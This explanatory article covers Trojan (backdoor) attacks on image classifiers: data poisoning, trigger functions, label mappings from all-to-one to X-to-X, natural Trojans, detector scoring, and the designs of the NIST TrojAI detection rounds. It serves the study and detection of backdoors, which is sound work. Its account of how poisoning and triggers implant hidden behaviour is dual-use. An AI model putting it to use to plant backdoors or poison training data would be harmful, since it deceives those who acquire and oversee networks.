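# Many-to-one and many-to-many label mappings in neural network Trojans, and how they are detected

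## What is a Trojan in a neural network, and what must a detector decide?

A Trojan, or backdoor, is hidden behaviour that an attacker puts into a neural network. A particular pattern in the input, called the trigger, activates it. Most research concerns image classifiers, which sort pictures into a fixed list of classes. A Trojaned classifier works normally on ordinary pictures but returns a wrong class that the attacker chose when a picture contains the trigger. The attacker may want the same wrong class for every picture or a different wrong class for each true class. This choice, called the label mapping, affects which detectors can find the Trojan.

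### How a second rule gets into a classifier

An image classifier receives an image as a list of numbers, the brightness values of its pixels. The network passes this list through a series of layers. Each layer computes weighted sums of the numbers it receives, adds a constant to each sum and applies a simple non-linear function. In symbols, layer i computes a_i = φ(w_i a_{i−1} + b_i), where a_{i−1} is the previous layer's output, w_i holds the weights, b_i holds the constants and φ is the non-linear function. The last layer produces one raw score per class. The softmax function converts these scores into probabilities that add up to one, and the class with the highest probability becomes the label. For example, if the raw scores for three classes are 4 for "stop sign", 1 for "speed limit" and 0.5 for "warning sign", softmax gives "stop sign" a probability of about 93%.

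Training adjusts a network's weights step by step to reduce the difference between its outputs and the labels on a large set of example images. The labels are the network's only source of information about what a stop sign is, so a person who can tamper with the examples can change what the network learns. In data poisoning, the attacker adds the trigger to some training images, changes their labels to the target class and mixes them into the training set.

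Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) did this with traffic signs in *BadNets*, the paper that introduced Trojan attacks on image classifiers. They used 8,612 photographs of US signs in three classes: stop, speed limit and warning. They pasted a yellow square, about the size of a Post-it note, onto the bottom of stop signs and relabelled those pictures "speed limit". Stop signs without a square kept the label "stop". Only the square separates the two groups, so the network can fit both sets of labels only if its output depends on the square. Majurski, Juba and colleagues (2020) use the same example to explain the problem in *Trojan Detection Evaluation*, written on behalf of NIST, the US standards institute.

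Gu and colleagues found three groups of neurons in the trained network's last convolutional layer (the last of the layers that scan the image for patterns) that became active only when the trigger was present. A few such neurons can overturn a prediction. Suppose that, in the made-up scores above, their activity raises "speed limit" from 1 to 7 and leaves the other two scores unchanged. Softmax now gives "speed limit" about 95%, even though the picture still contains everything that marks it as a stop sign. The real network misclassified 90.3% of the stop signs with a yellow square as speed-limit signs. The researchers also stuck an ordinary Post-it note on a stop sign near their office and photographed it, and the network labelled the photograph "speed limit" with 95% confidence.

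That 90.3% is the attack success rate, the share of triggered inputs that the network assigns to the attacker's target class. Clean accuracy, the share of inputs without a trigger that the network classifies correctly, was 89.3%, compared with 90.0% for a network trained without a Trojan.

The poisoning ratio is the number of triggered training examples divided by the size of the training set. The ratio an attack needs varies widely. *Odyssey* (Edraki, Karim and colleagues, 2020), which presents a public collection of 3,460 clean and Trojaned networks, uses ratios of 15 to 20%. Below about 10% the trigger worked less reliably, and at around 50% the networks performed poorly on ordinary images. *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2017) reports an attack success rate above 90% with around 50 poisoned images in a face-recognition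 training set of some 600,000, a ratio of less than 0.01%. The experiments differ in their tasks, triggers and mappings, so none of these figures is a general minimum.

### Why a test on clean images finds nothing

A buyer who receives a finished network will normally run it on images with known labels and accept it if the accuracy is high enough. Those images contain no trigger, so the test never activates the second rule. A larger test set of the same kind does not help, because the attacker can choose a trigger that hardly ever appears by chance.

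A Trojan doesn't reliably lower clean accuracy either. Gu and colleagues trained another traffic-sign network with a flower as the trigger, and its clean accuracy was 90.2%, slightly above that of the honestly trained network. Single classes look more suspicious: accuracy on speed-limit signs fell from 88.3% to 82.9% with the yellow square, and to 76.3% with a picture of a bomb. But a buyer could only notice these drops by comparison with an honestly trained network for the same task, which the buyer does not have. Without one, a weak class could just as well result from mediocre training.

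### Who trains the network, and who checks it

The usual threat model (the assumptions about what each side can do) reflects the cost of training, which leads many users to rent a training service or download a finished network. *A Survey of Trojan Attacks and Defenses to Deep Neural Networks* (Jin, Wen and colleagues, 2024) attributes the danger to this reliance on third parties. In the setting of Gu and colleagues, the user specifies the architecture and an outside trainer sends back the weights. The trainer may poison the data, change the training settings or set weights by hand, as long as the network still passes the user's accuracy test.

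Chen and colleagues gave their attacker much less power. The attacker can add a few examples to the training set, as an insider on a data-collection team might, but doesn't know the network or the rest of the data. Chen and colleagues also used a pair of reading glasses as a physical trigger. Different people could pass for the target person by wearing them, while another pair had no effect. A third early paper, *Trojaning Attack on Neural Networks*, targeted networks that someone else had already trained. Its method reconstructs a synthetic training set from the network, designs a trigger that strongly excites chosen neurons, and retrains the network using both.

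Retraining by the user does not reliably remove a Trojan either. Gu and colleagues took a Trojaned network for US signs and retrained its final layers on clean Swedish signs, as a user with little data would. The trigger then lowered accuracy on Swedish signs from 74.9% to 61.6%. In a network that started without a Trojan, the same trigger lowered accuracy only from 72.7% to 70.2%.

In most of this work, the defender is the buyer of a network, who has its weights and can run it on any input. The buyer perhaps also has a few clean images of each class, but has no example of the trigger and no access to the training data. TrojAI, a research programme of the US intelligence research agency IARPA for which NIST ran the detection tests, made roughly the same assumptions. Its final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall et al., 2026), says that organisations often acquire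 networks from vendors or public repositories and cannot see how they were trained. The threat remains largely confined to the laboratory. When the programme tried its detectors on networks from public repositories, it found no coordinated attacks on widely deployed systems.

A defender with other access can look elsewhere:

- **The training data.** Whoever holds the training set can search it for poisoned examples before or after training, for instance by checking whether the images under one label fall into two distinct groups inside the network.
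- **Live inputs.** Whoever operates the network can screen pictures as they arrive. STRIP, a method of this kind, blends each incoming picture with others and checks whether the prediction changes. A strong trigger tends to hold the prediction in place.
- **The finished network.** The buyer has only the weights and must judge the network before anyone puts it to use. Some detectors look for statistical oddities in the weights. Others use trigger inversion, a search by optimisation for a small change to the input that acts like a trigger.

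In one respect, a Trojan is hardest to detect by inspecting the finished network, because the buyer may never see a triggered image. This kind of inspection also produces the false alarms.

### Adversarial examples and natural Trojans

An adversarial example is an input altered, often too slightly for a person to notice, so that a network misclassifies it. The attacker computes a change that exploits weaknesses the network already has, usually a separate change for each image, and doesn't interfere with training. A Trojan trigger is a single pattern, or rule for altering images, that works on most images of the classes the attacker wants misclassified. It can be plainly visible, like a sticker, as long as a person would still recognise the sign.

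Universal adversarial perturbations make this distinction less clear. Each is one small change that makes a network misclassify many different images, and researchers can find them for networks that nobody has attacked. They have no set target class and must stay faint, but a detector that searches for one change that fools the network on many images could well find something similar. Reese and colleagues describe this confusion as a persistent problem in TrojAI. If a detector finds a patch that causes strong misclassification, the patch may be the attacker's trigger or an adversarial example created by the search. A badly trained network that keeps getting one class wrong can also look Trojaned.

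A natural Trojan is even harder to tell apart from a planted one, because it has every property of a trigger except that no attacker put it there. *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (Tao, Wang and colleagues, 2022) examined 56 normally trained networks from the internet. In one of them, a standard image classifier, a patch covering 0.9% of the picture sent 93.82% of the 50,000 validation images of ImageNet, a large public photograph collection, to a single class. A trigger that an attacker had planted in another ImageNet network covered 4.6%. All 56 networks had at least one such weakness, with 315 in total. A detector that reported a Trojan whenever this search succeeded would therefore have flagged every network in the sample. Existing scanners found at most 65 of the 315, so a better search would, on its own, produce more false alarms.

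Natural Trojans often come from real similarity between classes. *EX-RAY* (Liu, Shen and colleagues, 2021) describes a small patch, showing the eye and beak of a junco, that made a clean network classify 78% of hummingbird pictures as juncos. It reports the same effect in the second TrojAI dataset, whose artificial traffic signs sometimes differ only in a small symbol at the centre. By its count, up to 40% of the 552 clean networks in that dataset had natural Trojans that were hard to tell from planted ones. Limiting the search to small patches can avoid some false alarms, but it can also miss planted triggers, because the polygon triggers in that dataset ranged from 85 to 3,200 pixels. When a leading scanner searched for patches of up to 3,200 pixels, it wrongly flagged more than 400 of the 552 clean networks.

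Whether to call these false alarms depends on what the buyer wants to know. In *EX-RAY*, Liu and colleagues treat a natural Trojan as an unavoidable property of similar classes, for which nobody should blame the network's maker. A later paper by Tao and colleagues, which all six *EX-RAY* authors signed, considers it as dangerous as a planted one, since an attacker who finds it can use it in the same way. Both positions are reasonable, but the first concerns whether somebody tampered with the network and the second whether somebody can exploit it. TrojAI scored detectors on tampering, so flagging a clean network because of a natural Trojan counted as an error.

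The programme's own figures suggest that this happened less often. Reese and colleagues counted the clean test networks that at least half of the teams misjudged, using each team's best detector. In nine of the first twelve rounds these made up 4 to 14% of the clean networks, and in the other three, including the second, 3% or less. This does not contradict the 40% reported by Liu and colleagues, who counted networks in which one could find a natural trigger, whether or not it fooled most teams. The programme did not establish that the misjudged networks contained natural Trojans. NIST's testers had trained many networks to be robust to adversarial examples so that planted triggers would stand out, but the clean networks that most teams misjudged tended to be those with the strongest training of this sort. The pattern did not hold in every round, and nobody has shown that the training caused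 the errors.

### How to score a detector

A detector usually gives each network a score between 0 and 1, where a higher score means a Trojan is more likely. Suppose four Trojaned networks score 0.9, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.3, and four clean ones score 0.7, 0.4, 0.2 and 0.1. With an alarm threshold of 0.5, the detector flags three of the Trojaned networks and one clean one. Its accuracy, the share of all networks it judges correctly, is 6 out of 8, or 75%. This differs from the clean accuracy of a classifier. The detector's false positive rate is the share of clean networks it flags, here 1 out of 4, or 25%. For the scanner that flagged over 400 of 552 clean networks, the rate was above 72%.

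Both numbers change with the threshold, but ROC-AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, does not. The curve plots the share of Trojans caught against the false positive rate for every possible threshold. The area under it equals the chance that a randomly chosen Trojaned network scores higher than a randomly chosen clean one. The example has 16 such pairs. The four Trojaned networks score higher in 4, 4, 3 and 2 of them, 13 in all, so the ROC-AUC is 13/16, or about 0.81. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. Most teams in the second TrojAI round did not get above 0.80, according to Liu and colleagues.

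TrojAI at first ranked detectors by cross-entropy, which penalises confident mistakes very heavily. Reese and colleagues report that teams then spent much of their effort adjusting their probabilities, for example by clipping extreme values, and the programme moved to ROC-AUC. ROC-AUC depends only on how the scores rank the networks, but a buyer with one network to judge still has to choose a threshold. If every score in the example were divided by ten, the ROC-AUC would stay at 0.81, while a threshold of 0.5 would no longer detect any Trojans.

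The false positive rate also matters more in practice than in a contest. Roughly half of TrojAI's networks had Trojans, and with that share, three out of four alarms from the example detector would be correct. If only one network in a hundred had a Trojan, the detector would raise seven or eight correct alarms and almost 250 false ones for every 1,000 networks it checked.

### The missing mapping

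Gu and colleagues tested two kinds of label mapping in their first experiments, on handwritten digits. For each of the 90 ordered pairs of different digits, they trained a network whose trigger changed the first digit's label to the second. They also trained networks in which a single trigger changed every digit's label to the next one up, such as 3 to 4. This second kind of Trojan mislabelled more than 99% of triggered digits as intended, and the network's average error on clean digits was 0.48%, against 0.50% for a network without a Trojan. A buyer who checked only accuracy on clean digits could not have told either kind of Trojaned network from one without a Trojan, or the two kinds from each other.

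The buyer therefore knows neither the trigger nor the classes it connects, and trigger inversion needs an assumption about both. The search has to start from images of one class, or of all classes together, and push them towards a target class. The buyer must choose these source and target classes without knowing whether the Trojan has one target class or ten.

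## Which label mappings are possible?

An attacker can choose from many more mappings than the two Gu and colleagues tested on digits. In *UMD*, Xiang, Xiong and Li (2023) define the X2X (X-to-X) family of attacks, where X stands for an arbitrary number of classes. It covers every way of giving source classes fixed targets under one trigger. Most of the names in the literature refer to special cases of X2X.

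### One trigger and a set of class pairs

An X-to-X attack consists of a trigger function δ, which turns a clean picture into a triggered one, and a set A of ordered class pairs (s, t), where s is a source class and t is its target class. For a sticker, the trigger function is

δ(x) = (1 − m) ⊙ x + m ⊙ u

Here m is a mask with the value 1 at the pixels under the sticker and 0 elsewhere, u holds the sticker's colours, and ⊙ multiplies pixel by pixel. For a faint pattern across the whole picture, δ adds the same small change to every picture and clips the result to the permitted brightness range. The pairs in A must meet two conditions:

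- In every pair, s and t are different classes.
- No source class appears in more than one pair.

In a perfect attack, the network labels every triggered picture of class s as t, for all pairs in A, and still classifies pictures without a trigger as well as it can.

The first condition excludes pairs that would change nothing. The second is necessary because a classifier returns one label per picture. Suppose an attacker wants the same yellow square to turn stop signs into both speed-limit signs and warning signs. Each stop sign with the square gets one label, so it counts as a success for at most one pair, and the two attack success rates can't add up to more than 100%. Poisoning the training set with both labels doesn't help. If half of the triggered stop signs are labeled "speed limit" and half "warning", the best the network can do is give each label a probability of about 50%. Two source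 classes can share a target without this conflict.

Together, the conditions make the mapping a mathematical function. Under the trigger, each class has exactly one intended label, which is the target for a source class and the class's own label otherwise. An attack that only makes the network less accurate, without determining which wrong labels it gives, has no label mapping and falls outside the definition. An example is the trigger that Gu and colleagues carried over to Swedish traffic signs.

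"One trigger" means one function δ, which can visibly change each picture differently. The WaNet trigger, for example, warps images slightly, so the pixel differences vary between pictures. Xiang and colleagues point out that such triggers still use one common function.

### The named types

The table uses a classifier for the digits 0 to 4. Each row gives an example of one type of mapping, and each entry is the label the attacker wants for a triggered picture of that column's digit. A dash means the digit is not a source class, so its label should stay the same.

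| Mapping | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | Source classes | Target classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All-to-one | 2 | 2 | – | 2 | 2 | 4 | 1 |
| X-to-one | 2 | – | – | 2 | – | 2 | 1 |
| One-to-one | 2 | – | – | – | – | 1 | 1 |
| Cyclic all-to-all | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Random all-to-all | 1 | 0 | 3 | 4 | 2 | 5 | 5 |
| All-to-X | 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 3 | 5 | 2 |
| Partial, 3-to-3 | 4 | 3 | – | 0 | – | 3 | 3 |
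| Mixed | 2 | 2 | – | 4 | – | 3 | 2 |

An **all-to-one** Trojan sends inputs from every class except the target to the target class. If the target is 2, a 2 with the trigger simply keeps its label. Gao, Kim and colleagues (2019), in *Design and Evaluation of a Multi-Domain Trojan Detection Method*, which extends STRIP to text and audio, describe this kind of Trojan as "input-agnostic", meaning that the network returns the attacker's class whatever the rest of the input contains. The reading glasses that let different people pass for one target person work this way.

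**X-to-one and one-to-one.** An X-to-one attack, also called a "partial backdoor", has a single target class and any number of source classes. If there is only one source class, as with the stop signs classified as speed-limit signs, the attack is one-to-one.

**All-to-all.** Many papers divide attacks only into all-to-one and all-to-all. *Towards Unified Robustness Against Both Backdoor and Adversarial Attacks* (Niu, Sun and colleagues, 2024) defines all-to-all loosely, as an attack whose target labels can differ between classes. Its example is y + 1, where y is the number of the true class. The last class has to map back to the first, so the full rule for K classes numbered from 0 is (y + 1) mod K, the remainder when y + 1 is divided by K. Xiang and colleagues use a more general version, the random all-to-all attack, which randomly assigns targets to sources one-to-one. The cyclic rule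 is one possible outcome. In the table's example, 0 and 1 swap labels while 2, 3 and 4 rotate among themselves. In an all-to-X mapping, every class is also a source, but classes can share a target.

**Partial mappings.** Xiang and colleagues trained 2-to-2, 5-to-5 and 8-to-8 attacks on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of 60,000 small photographs in ten classes. On German traffic signs, which have 43 classes, they trained attacks as large as 40-to-40. The names suggest that each attack had as many target classes as source classes, but Xiang and colleagues say only that the pairs were "randomly selected". If each of five source classes in CIFAR-10 received a target independently at random, all five targets would differ only about 31% of the time. With eight source classes, all eight targets would differ about 2% of the time. Some of the 8-to-8 attacks may therefore have had fewer than eight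 target classes.

**Mixed.** Edraki and colleagues added this type when they built their collection of networks. It combines their first two kinds of mapping, so some source classes share a target and others have their own. It also leaves the labels of some triggered pictures unchanged. In the table's example, 0 and 1 both become 2, 3 becomes 4, and the trigger should have no effect on 2 and 4. Under the definition by Xiang and colleagues, this is an ordinary X-to-X mapping with three pairs.

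Training can produce most of these types. The main tests by Xiang and colleagues included 280 attacked networks, all with an attack success rate above 78% and almost no loss of clean accuracy. The exceptions were 8-to-8 and random all-to-all attacks on Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet with larger pictures. These attacks mostly failed when the trigger was a small patch, and the researchers left them out. Both mappings worked there when the trigger was a faint pattern across the whole picture, so the failure depended on the trigger as well as the mapping.

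### When the trigger affects other classes

A dash in the table shows what the attacker intends, which may differ from what the network does. The X-to-X definition sets a goal for triggered pictures of the source classes and for clean pictures, but none for triggered pictures of the remaining classes. An attacker who poisons only the source classes gives the network no examples of how to label triggered pictures of the other classes.

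In ten one-to-one attacks on CIFAR-10, Xiang and colleagues added the trigger to pictures of classes that were not part of the attack and counted how many received the target label. For several of these classes, more than 80% did. The researchers call this collateral damage and attribute it to the link that training creates between the trigger and the target class. An attack planned as one-to-one can therefore produce something close to an X-to-one mapping.

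An attacker can counter this by adding triggered pictures of other classes with their correct labels, which trains the network to ignore the trigger on those classes. The unchanged labels in the mixed mapping of Edraki and colleagues provide examples of this kind. A dash can therefore mean either that the network learned to ignore the trigger on that class or that it was never trained on triggered pictures of that class. Two papers that report "one-to-one" attacks may have studied networks that behave quite differently on the other classes.

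### How many mappings there are

A few counting rules give the number of possible label mappings for a classifier with K classes and one trigger. The table shows this number for three classes (as in the first traffic-sign network), ten classes (CIFAR-10) and 43 classes (German traffic signs).

| Type of mapping | Formula | K = 3 | K = 10 | K = 43 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All-to-one | K | 3 | 10 | 43 |
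| One-to-one | K(K − 1) | 6 | 90 | 1,806 |
| Any mapping with a single target | K(2^(K−1) − 1) | 9 | 5,110 | about 1.9 × 10^14 |
| Permutations that move every class | K!/e, rounded | 2 | 1,334,961 | about 2.2 × 10^52 |
| All X-to-X mappings | K^K − 1 | 26 | 9,999,999,999 | about 1.7 × 10^70 |

An all-to-one mapping depends only on the target class, so ten classes allow ten such mappings. For a one-to-one mapping, the attacker picks one of ten source classes and one of the nine other classes as its target, which gives 10 × 9 = 90 mappings.

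If the mapping has a single target but any number of sources, each of the nine other classes can be a source or not, which gives 2^9 = 512 combinations. One of them has no source and isn't an attack, so 511 remain for each target, or 5,110 for all ten targets. This total includes the 10 all-to-one and 90 one-to-one mappings.

The random all-to-all attack needs a permutation, an assignment in which every class serves as a target exactly once, and no class may keep its own label. Ten classes have 10! = 3,628,800 permutations. To remove those that leave a class in place, subtract 10 × 9!, the number of ways to fix one class and arrange the rest. This subtracts permutations with two fixed classes twice, so 45 × 8! has to go back in, one term for each of the 45 pairs of classes. Continuing with alternating signs gives

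10! × (1 − 1/1! + 1/2! − 1/3! + … + 1/10!) = 1,334,961

The sum in brackets is very close to 1/e, so roughly 37% of all permutations qualify. With three classes, there are 6 − 6 + 3 − 1 = 2 such permutations, one rotation in each direction.

In the general X-to-X case, each class can keep its label or go to one of nine others, which gives it ten options. The choices are independent, so there are 10^10 combinations, or 9,999,999,999 without the one in which every class keeps its label. Only about one in two million of these mappings has a single target class, and about one in 7,500 is a permutation that moves every class. In most of the rest, several targets each receive pictures from one or more classes. These counts don't indicate which mappings attackers are likely to choose. For example, someone who wants to get past a face-recognition system needs only one target.

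There are too many possible mappings for a detector to test one by one. Xiang and colleagues needed about 0.3 hours on one graphics card to check a CIFAR-10 network, including a trigger search for each of the 90 class pairs, or about 12 seconds per pair. If testing a whole mapping took equally long, which is optimistic for mappings with many sources, the ten all-to-one mappings would take two minutes and the 5,110 single-target mappings about 17 hours. The permutations would take about half a year and the full X-to-X family about 3,800 years. With 43 classes, the single-target mappings alone would take around 70 million years.

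The number of class pairs grows far more slowly than the number of possible mappings. Ten classes have only 90 ordered pairs, and every X-to-X mapping on those classes consists of at most 10 of them. Even 43 classes have only 1,806 pairs. A detector can therefore search for a trigger for each pair, then work out which pairs belong to the same attack. The second step is needed because a successful search for one pair may have found only a natural Trojan.

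### "Many-to-many" and "one-to-one"

The usual names for these mappings conflict with their mathematical meanings. Edraki and colleagues use "many-to-many" for a mapping that sends each true class to a different target class. A mathematician would call that function one-to-one, since no two inputs share an output. In the Trojan literature, the names refer to the number of source and target classes, so a "one-to-one" attack has one of each and a "many-to-many" attack has many of each, even though each source has only one target. In mathematics, a many-to-many relation could also give one source several targets, which the second condition of the X-to-X definition excludes.

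The meaning of "many-to-one" also varies. Edraki and colleagues apply it to networks in which all triggered pictures get one fixed label, so their many-to-one results concern all-to-one attacks. They also describe one-to-one as a variation of many-to-one. By that usage, the term covers all 5,110 single-target mappings on ten classes, which have anywhere from one to nine source classes. An experiment on a "many-to-one" Trojan might therefore have poisoned every class or only two.

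### More than one trigger

A network can also contain several triggers, each with its own label mapping. The rule against two targets for one source applies to each trigger separately. For example, a yellow square could make the network classify stop signs as speed-limit signs while a flower makes it classify them as warning signs, because the network can distinguish images with the square from images with the flower.

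A network can contain several all-to-one attacks, each with its own trigger and a different target class. Xiang and colleagues call this an N-to-N attack and distinguish it from X-to-X attacks, which have one trigger. The two can have the same target classes, so the number of target classes is not enough to identify a Trojan's mapping. For example, in a ten-class network, ten triggers, one for each target class, together connect all 90 class pairs. A cyclic all-to-all attack also has ten target classes, but its single trigger connects only ten pairs.

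Several triggers can also share a target. In *Shortcuts Everywhere and Nowhere*, Li, He and colleagues (2024) planted ten different triggers in one network, using a separate 1% of the CIFAR-10 training set (500 pictures) for each. Their results are averages over four network architectures. The attack success rate was 98.50% when all triggers shared one target class, 88.04% when every trigger followed the cyclic rule, and 86.40% in a third arrangement called "All2Random". Clean accuracy was above 95% in all three cases.

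All2Random is easy to confuse with the random all-to-all attack of Xiang and colleagues, which has one trigger and a different target for every class. Li and colleagues' formula for All2Random replaces the label of a poisoned picture with a random draw from the K classes. If they had made a new draw for every picture, no network could have predicted the labels of new triggered pictures more than about 10% of the time. A success rate of 86.40% is possible only if the draws stayed fixed, probably with one target for each trigger, which would make each trigger's mapping all-to-one. One target per trigger would also fit their stated aim of imitating several attackers who have no target in common.

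The differences grew when the researchers used less poison. With ten poisoned pictures per trigger, the average success rate was 33.25% for the shared target, 23.28% for All2Random and 2.97% for the cyclic rule. Li and colleagues suspect that cyclic relabelling makes the triggers interfere with one another. Much of the gap may have a simpler explanation, which is that the cyclic rule spreads the ten pictures over ten class pairs, about one for each, while a shared target uses all ten to train the network on the same label.

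The ten triggers coexisted because the network learned them in the same training run. In another experiment, Li and colleagues added the triggers one at a time, training the network further after each addition. A single-pixel trigger that had worked on 91.85% of pictures worked on only 40.95% after they added a second trigger, and on 2.48% after a third. Some triggers also activated Trojans planted with a different trigger, particularly when the patterns looked alike. In such a network, the number of triggers the attacker planted can differ from the number that work.

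An attacker can also blend several patterns into the same picture. Li and colleagues blended four trigger patterns and gave the blend one target class, reaching a success rate of at least 90%. Under the X-to-X definition, the blend is a single trigger because one function δ applies all four patterns. At the end of training, two of the patterns still worked to some extent on their own, with success rates of 52.86% and 21.37%.

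## Which label mappings do the NIST detection rounds contain?

The TrojAI programme built 19,264 networks for testing detectors, roughly half of them with Trojans, and published their designs. None of the published designs for image classifiers has a single trigger that sends different source classes to different targets, although nearly all of the roughly ten billion possible mappings on ten classes have more than one target class.

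### How TrojAI tested detectors

IARPA presented the programme to prospective research teams in February 2019, and work began in 2020. The aim was to develop software that buyers could use to check a finished network for Trojans. Reese and colleagues recount that IARPA extended the programme in 2022 to cover more kinds of network and the repair of Trojaned ones. Contracted teams wrote the detectors, while NIST and several partners built the networks and ran the tests. Anyone else could enter a detector on the public leaderboard.

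Most rounds had three sets of networks. NIST released the training set along with the correct answer for each network, and kept the test set on its own machines. Teams could submit a new version of their detector about every twelve hours, so they could gradually fit it to the test set by watching the score. NIST kept a third set, the holdout networks, to check for this.

NIST's *Submission* describes the sealed evaluation. A team packs its detector into a container, a single file with all the software the detector needs. NIST runs the container in a virtual machine without a network connection and gives it one neural network at a time. The detector must return one number, the probability that the network has a Trojan. If it crashes or runs out of time, NIST records 0.5. Reese and colleagues considered sending the test networks to the teams instead, but people could then have examined them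 by hand, and the programme's goal was automatic detection.

Of the 19,264 networks, 6,790 are image classifiers and 6,882 process text. Another 2,568 perform security tasks such as recognising malware, 1,912 control agents in simulated worlds, 918 detect objects in pictures, and 194 are large language models. The testers also trained 28,235 networks that they left out of the rounds. Some were surplus, and others had failed the criteria for accuracy or attack success rate, according to NIST's *Trojan Detection Software Challenge* (2025). The scores therefore apply to well-trained networks with working Trojans.

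### The cross-entropy score

For the first rounds, the leaderboard ranked detectors by cross-entropy. Let y be 1 for a Trojaned network and 0 for a clean one, and let p be the probability of a Trojan that the detector returns. The penalty for that network is

L = −[y ln p + (1 − y) ln(1 − p)]

where ln is the natural logarithm. The score is the average penalty over all test networks, and lower is better. Only one of the two terms counts for any network, because either y or 1 − y is zero. A detector that always answers 0.5 gets −ln 0.5 = 0.693 for every network, Trojaned or not, so a score of 0.693 requires no detection at all.

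The detector from the earlier scoring example gave four Trojaned networks 0.9, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.3, and four clean ones 0.7, 0.4, 0.2 and 0.1. Its penalties for the Trojaned networks are 0.105, 0.223, 0.511 and 1.204. The clean networks have the same four penalties in reverse order, so the average is 0.511. If the detector had given the last Trojaned network 0.001 instead of 0.3, that network's penalty would rise to 6.908 and the average to 1.22, far worse than the constant guess. Its accuracy would still be 75%, because with an alarm threshold of 0.5 it would miss that network either way.

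To complete Round 1, a team had to score below 0.3465, half the value for constant guessing. *TrojAI Round 1 Completion* (2020) reports holdout results for four teams that had met this target on the test set. Two stayed below it, the better one with 0.225 and a ROC-AUC of 0.97. The other two scored 0.399 and 0.414. The organisers concluded that the teams as a group had not overfitted the test set. That conclusion is generous given that two of the four teams missed the target, although with 100 holdout networks and 95% confidence margins of around 0.1, chance could also have pushed a team above it.

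Round 1 also had a fault, because a software bug left two of its 100 test networks counted as Trojaned although they contained no trigger. Correctly giving each of them a 1% probability of a Trojan would have added 0.09 to a detector's score.

### What the image rounds contained

NIST numbers its rounds and also gives them dataset names that combine a task with a month. Round 1 is *image-classification-jun2020*, Round 2 is *image-classification-aug2020*, Round 3 is *image-classification-dec2020* and Round 11 is *image-classification-sep2022*. NIST's data record *Trojan Detection Software Challenge* matches Round 4 to *image-classification-feb2021*. The organisers opened Round 4 on 17 December 2020 with the announcement *Round4 Is Now Live*, so the month in a dataset name is not always the month the round opened.

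NIST's *TrojAI Test and Evaluation Documentation* lists Rounds 5 to 9 as text rounds and Round 10 as an object detection round. In *image-classification-sep2022 (Round11) is Live on the Leaderboard*, Michael Majurski of NIST explained that the programme returned to image classification in Round 11 to measure progress since Round 4.

The table covers the five image classification rounds that tested detection. The network counts include the training, test and holdout sets. A dash means the cited documents do not give the value.

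| Round | Month in name | Networks | Classes | Trigger types | Adversarial training | Triggers per Trojaned network | Source classes per trigger | Target classes per trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | June 2020 | 1,200 | 5 | Polygons | None listed | 1 | – | 1 |
| 2 | August 2020 | 1,392 | 5–25 | Polygons, photo filters | No | 1 | 1, 2 or all | 1 |
| 3 | December 2020 | 1,584 | 5–25 | Polygons, photo filters | Yes | 1 | 1, 2 or all | 1 |
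| 4 | February 2021 | 1,583 | – | Some with conditions | Yes | 1 or more | 1 in the described designs | 1 |
| 11 | September 2022 | 720 | Up to about 130 | Polygons, photo filters, some with conditions | None listed | 1, 2 or 4 | 1 in the described designs | 1 |

All five rounds used artificial traffic signs on photographs of real roads. A polygon trigger is a single-colour patch with 3 to 12 sides, pasted onto the sign. A photo filter changes the whole picture, for instance to sepia. In adversarial training, the network also trains on adversarial examples with their correct labels, so that it learns to resist them. For Round 3, the testers attacked 10% or 30% of the training batches and allowed each pixel value to change by up to 4, 8 or 16 steps out of 255.

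### Checking the claim about rounds 0 to 3

Edraki and colleagues state that rounds 0 to 3 contain only many-to-one mappings and two variants, one-to-one and two-to-one. They use "many-to-one" to mean all-to-one.

For Round 2, the claim matches the documentation. NIST designed the round around three main factors: the number of classes, the type of trigger, and the number of classes the trigger attacks (one, two or all). It recorded a single target class for each trigger. The Round 4 announcement describes several triggers in one network as new, so a Trojaned network in Round 2 had one trigger with one target, and its mapping was one-to-one, two-to-one or all-to-one. Round 3 used the same design and added adversarial training.

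The evidence for Round 1 is weaker. NIST refers to "the target class" of a poisoned network but doesn't state how many source classes there were, so the description fits the claim but doesn't prove the part about sources. Round 0 hardly matters because it was a dry run with 200 networks to try out the testing system. In *challenge round 0 dry run test dataset*, NIST warns researchers not to use it.

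The claim therefore holds for the relevant rounds, and their range of mappings is narrow even among those with a single target. A ten-class network allows 90 one-to-one, 360 two-to-one and 10 all-to-one mappings, which together make up 460 of the 5,110 possible single-target mappings. No mapping in Rounds 2 and 3 has more than two source classes but fewer than all of them, though this gap is small in the smallest networks, where two classes are nearly all the possible sources.

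NIST publishes a file with the properties of each network, so researchers can check whether Trojans with one source class were harder to detect than Trojans with all classes as sources. The number of target classes under one trigger never varied, so the results can't show whether it affects detection.

### Several triggers in one network

From Round 4 on, a network could have more than one trigger. Reese and colleagues report up to four, each with its own source and target class. In their example, one trigger turns class 2 into class 3 and another turns class 5 into class 1. Each trigger has only one source-target pair, so this is not a 2-to-2 mapping, even though the network has two source classes and two target classes in total. If the first trigger appears on a picture of class 5, the label should stay the same.

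Reese and colleagues call this a class-conditional trigger. To teach the networks this behavior, the testers also put triggers on pictures of other classes and kept the correct labels. In Round 11 they added many more of these harmless triggers and used some to train clean networks too, so having polygons in the training data was no longer a sign of a Trojan.

Some networks had what Reese and colleagues call a one-to-two mapping. For example, a red polygon might change class 2 to class 3, and a blue polygon might change class 2 to class 4. These are two triggers with one target each, like the yellow square and the flower on stop signs.

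Round 11 contains a less obvious case. Some of its triggers work only in a particular place on the sign, in a particular colour or with a particular texture. NIST explains that, with the condition on place, two polygons of the same shape and colour can send one source class to different targets, depending on where they sit. Under the definition by Xiang and colleagues, these are two triggers, because the trigger is the function δ that changes the picture, and pasting a polygon at the lower left is a different function from pasting it at the upper right. If the polygon were treated as one trigger wherever it appeared, the source class would have two targets and there would be no label mapping at all. Under either reading, no single trigger sends several source classes each to its own target.

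The programme's own classification of triggers by class does not include many-to-many mappings, in which a trigger works on many classes and the target depends on the source. Reese and colleagues distinguish global triggers, which send any class to one target, from class-conditional triggers, which send a specific source class to a specific target. Their other conditions concern place and colour. They mention no many-to-many trigger for the image rounds.

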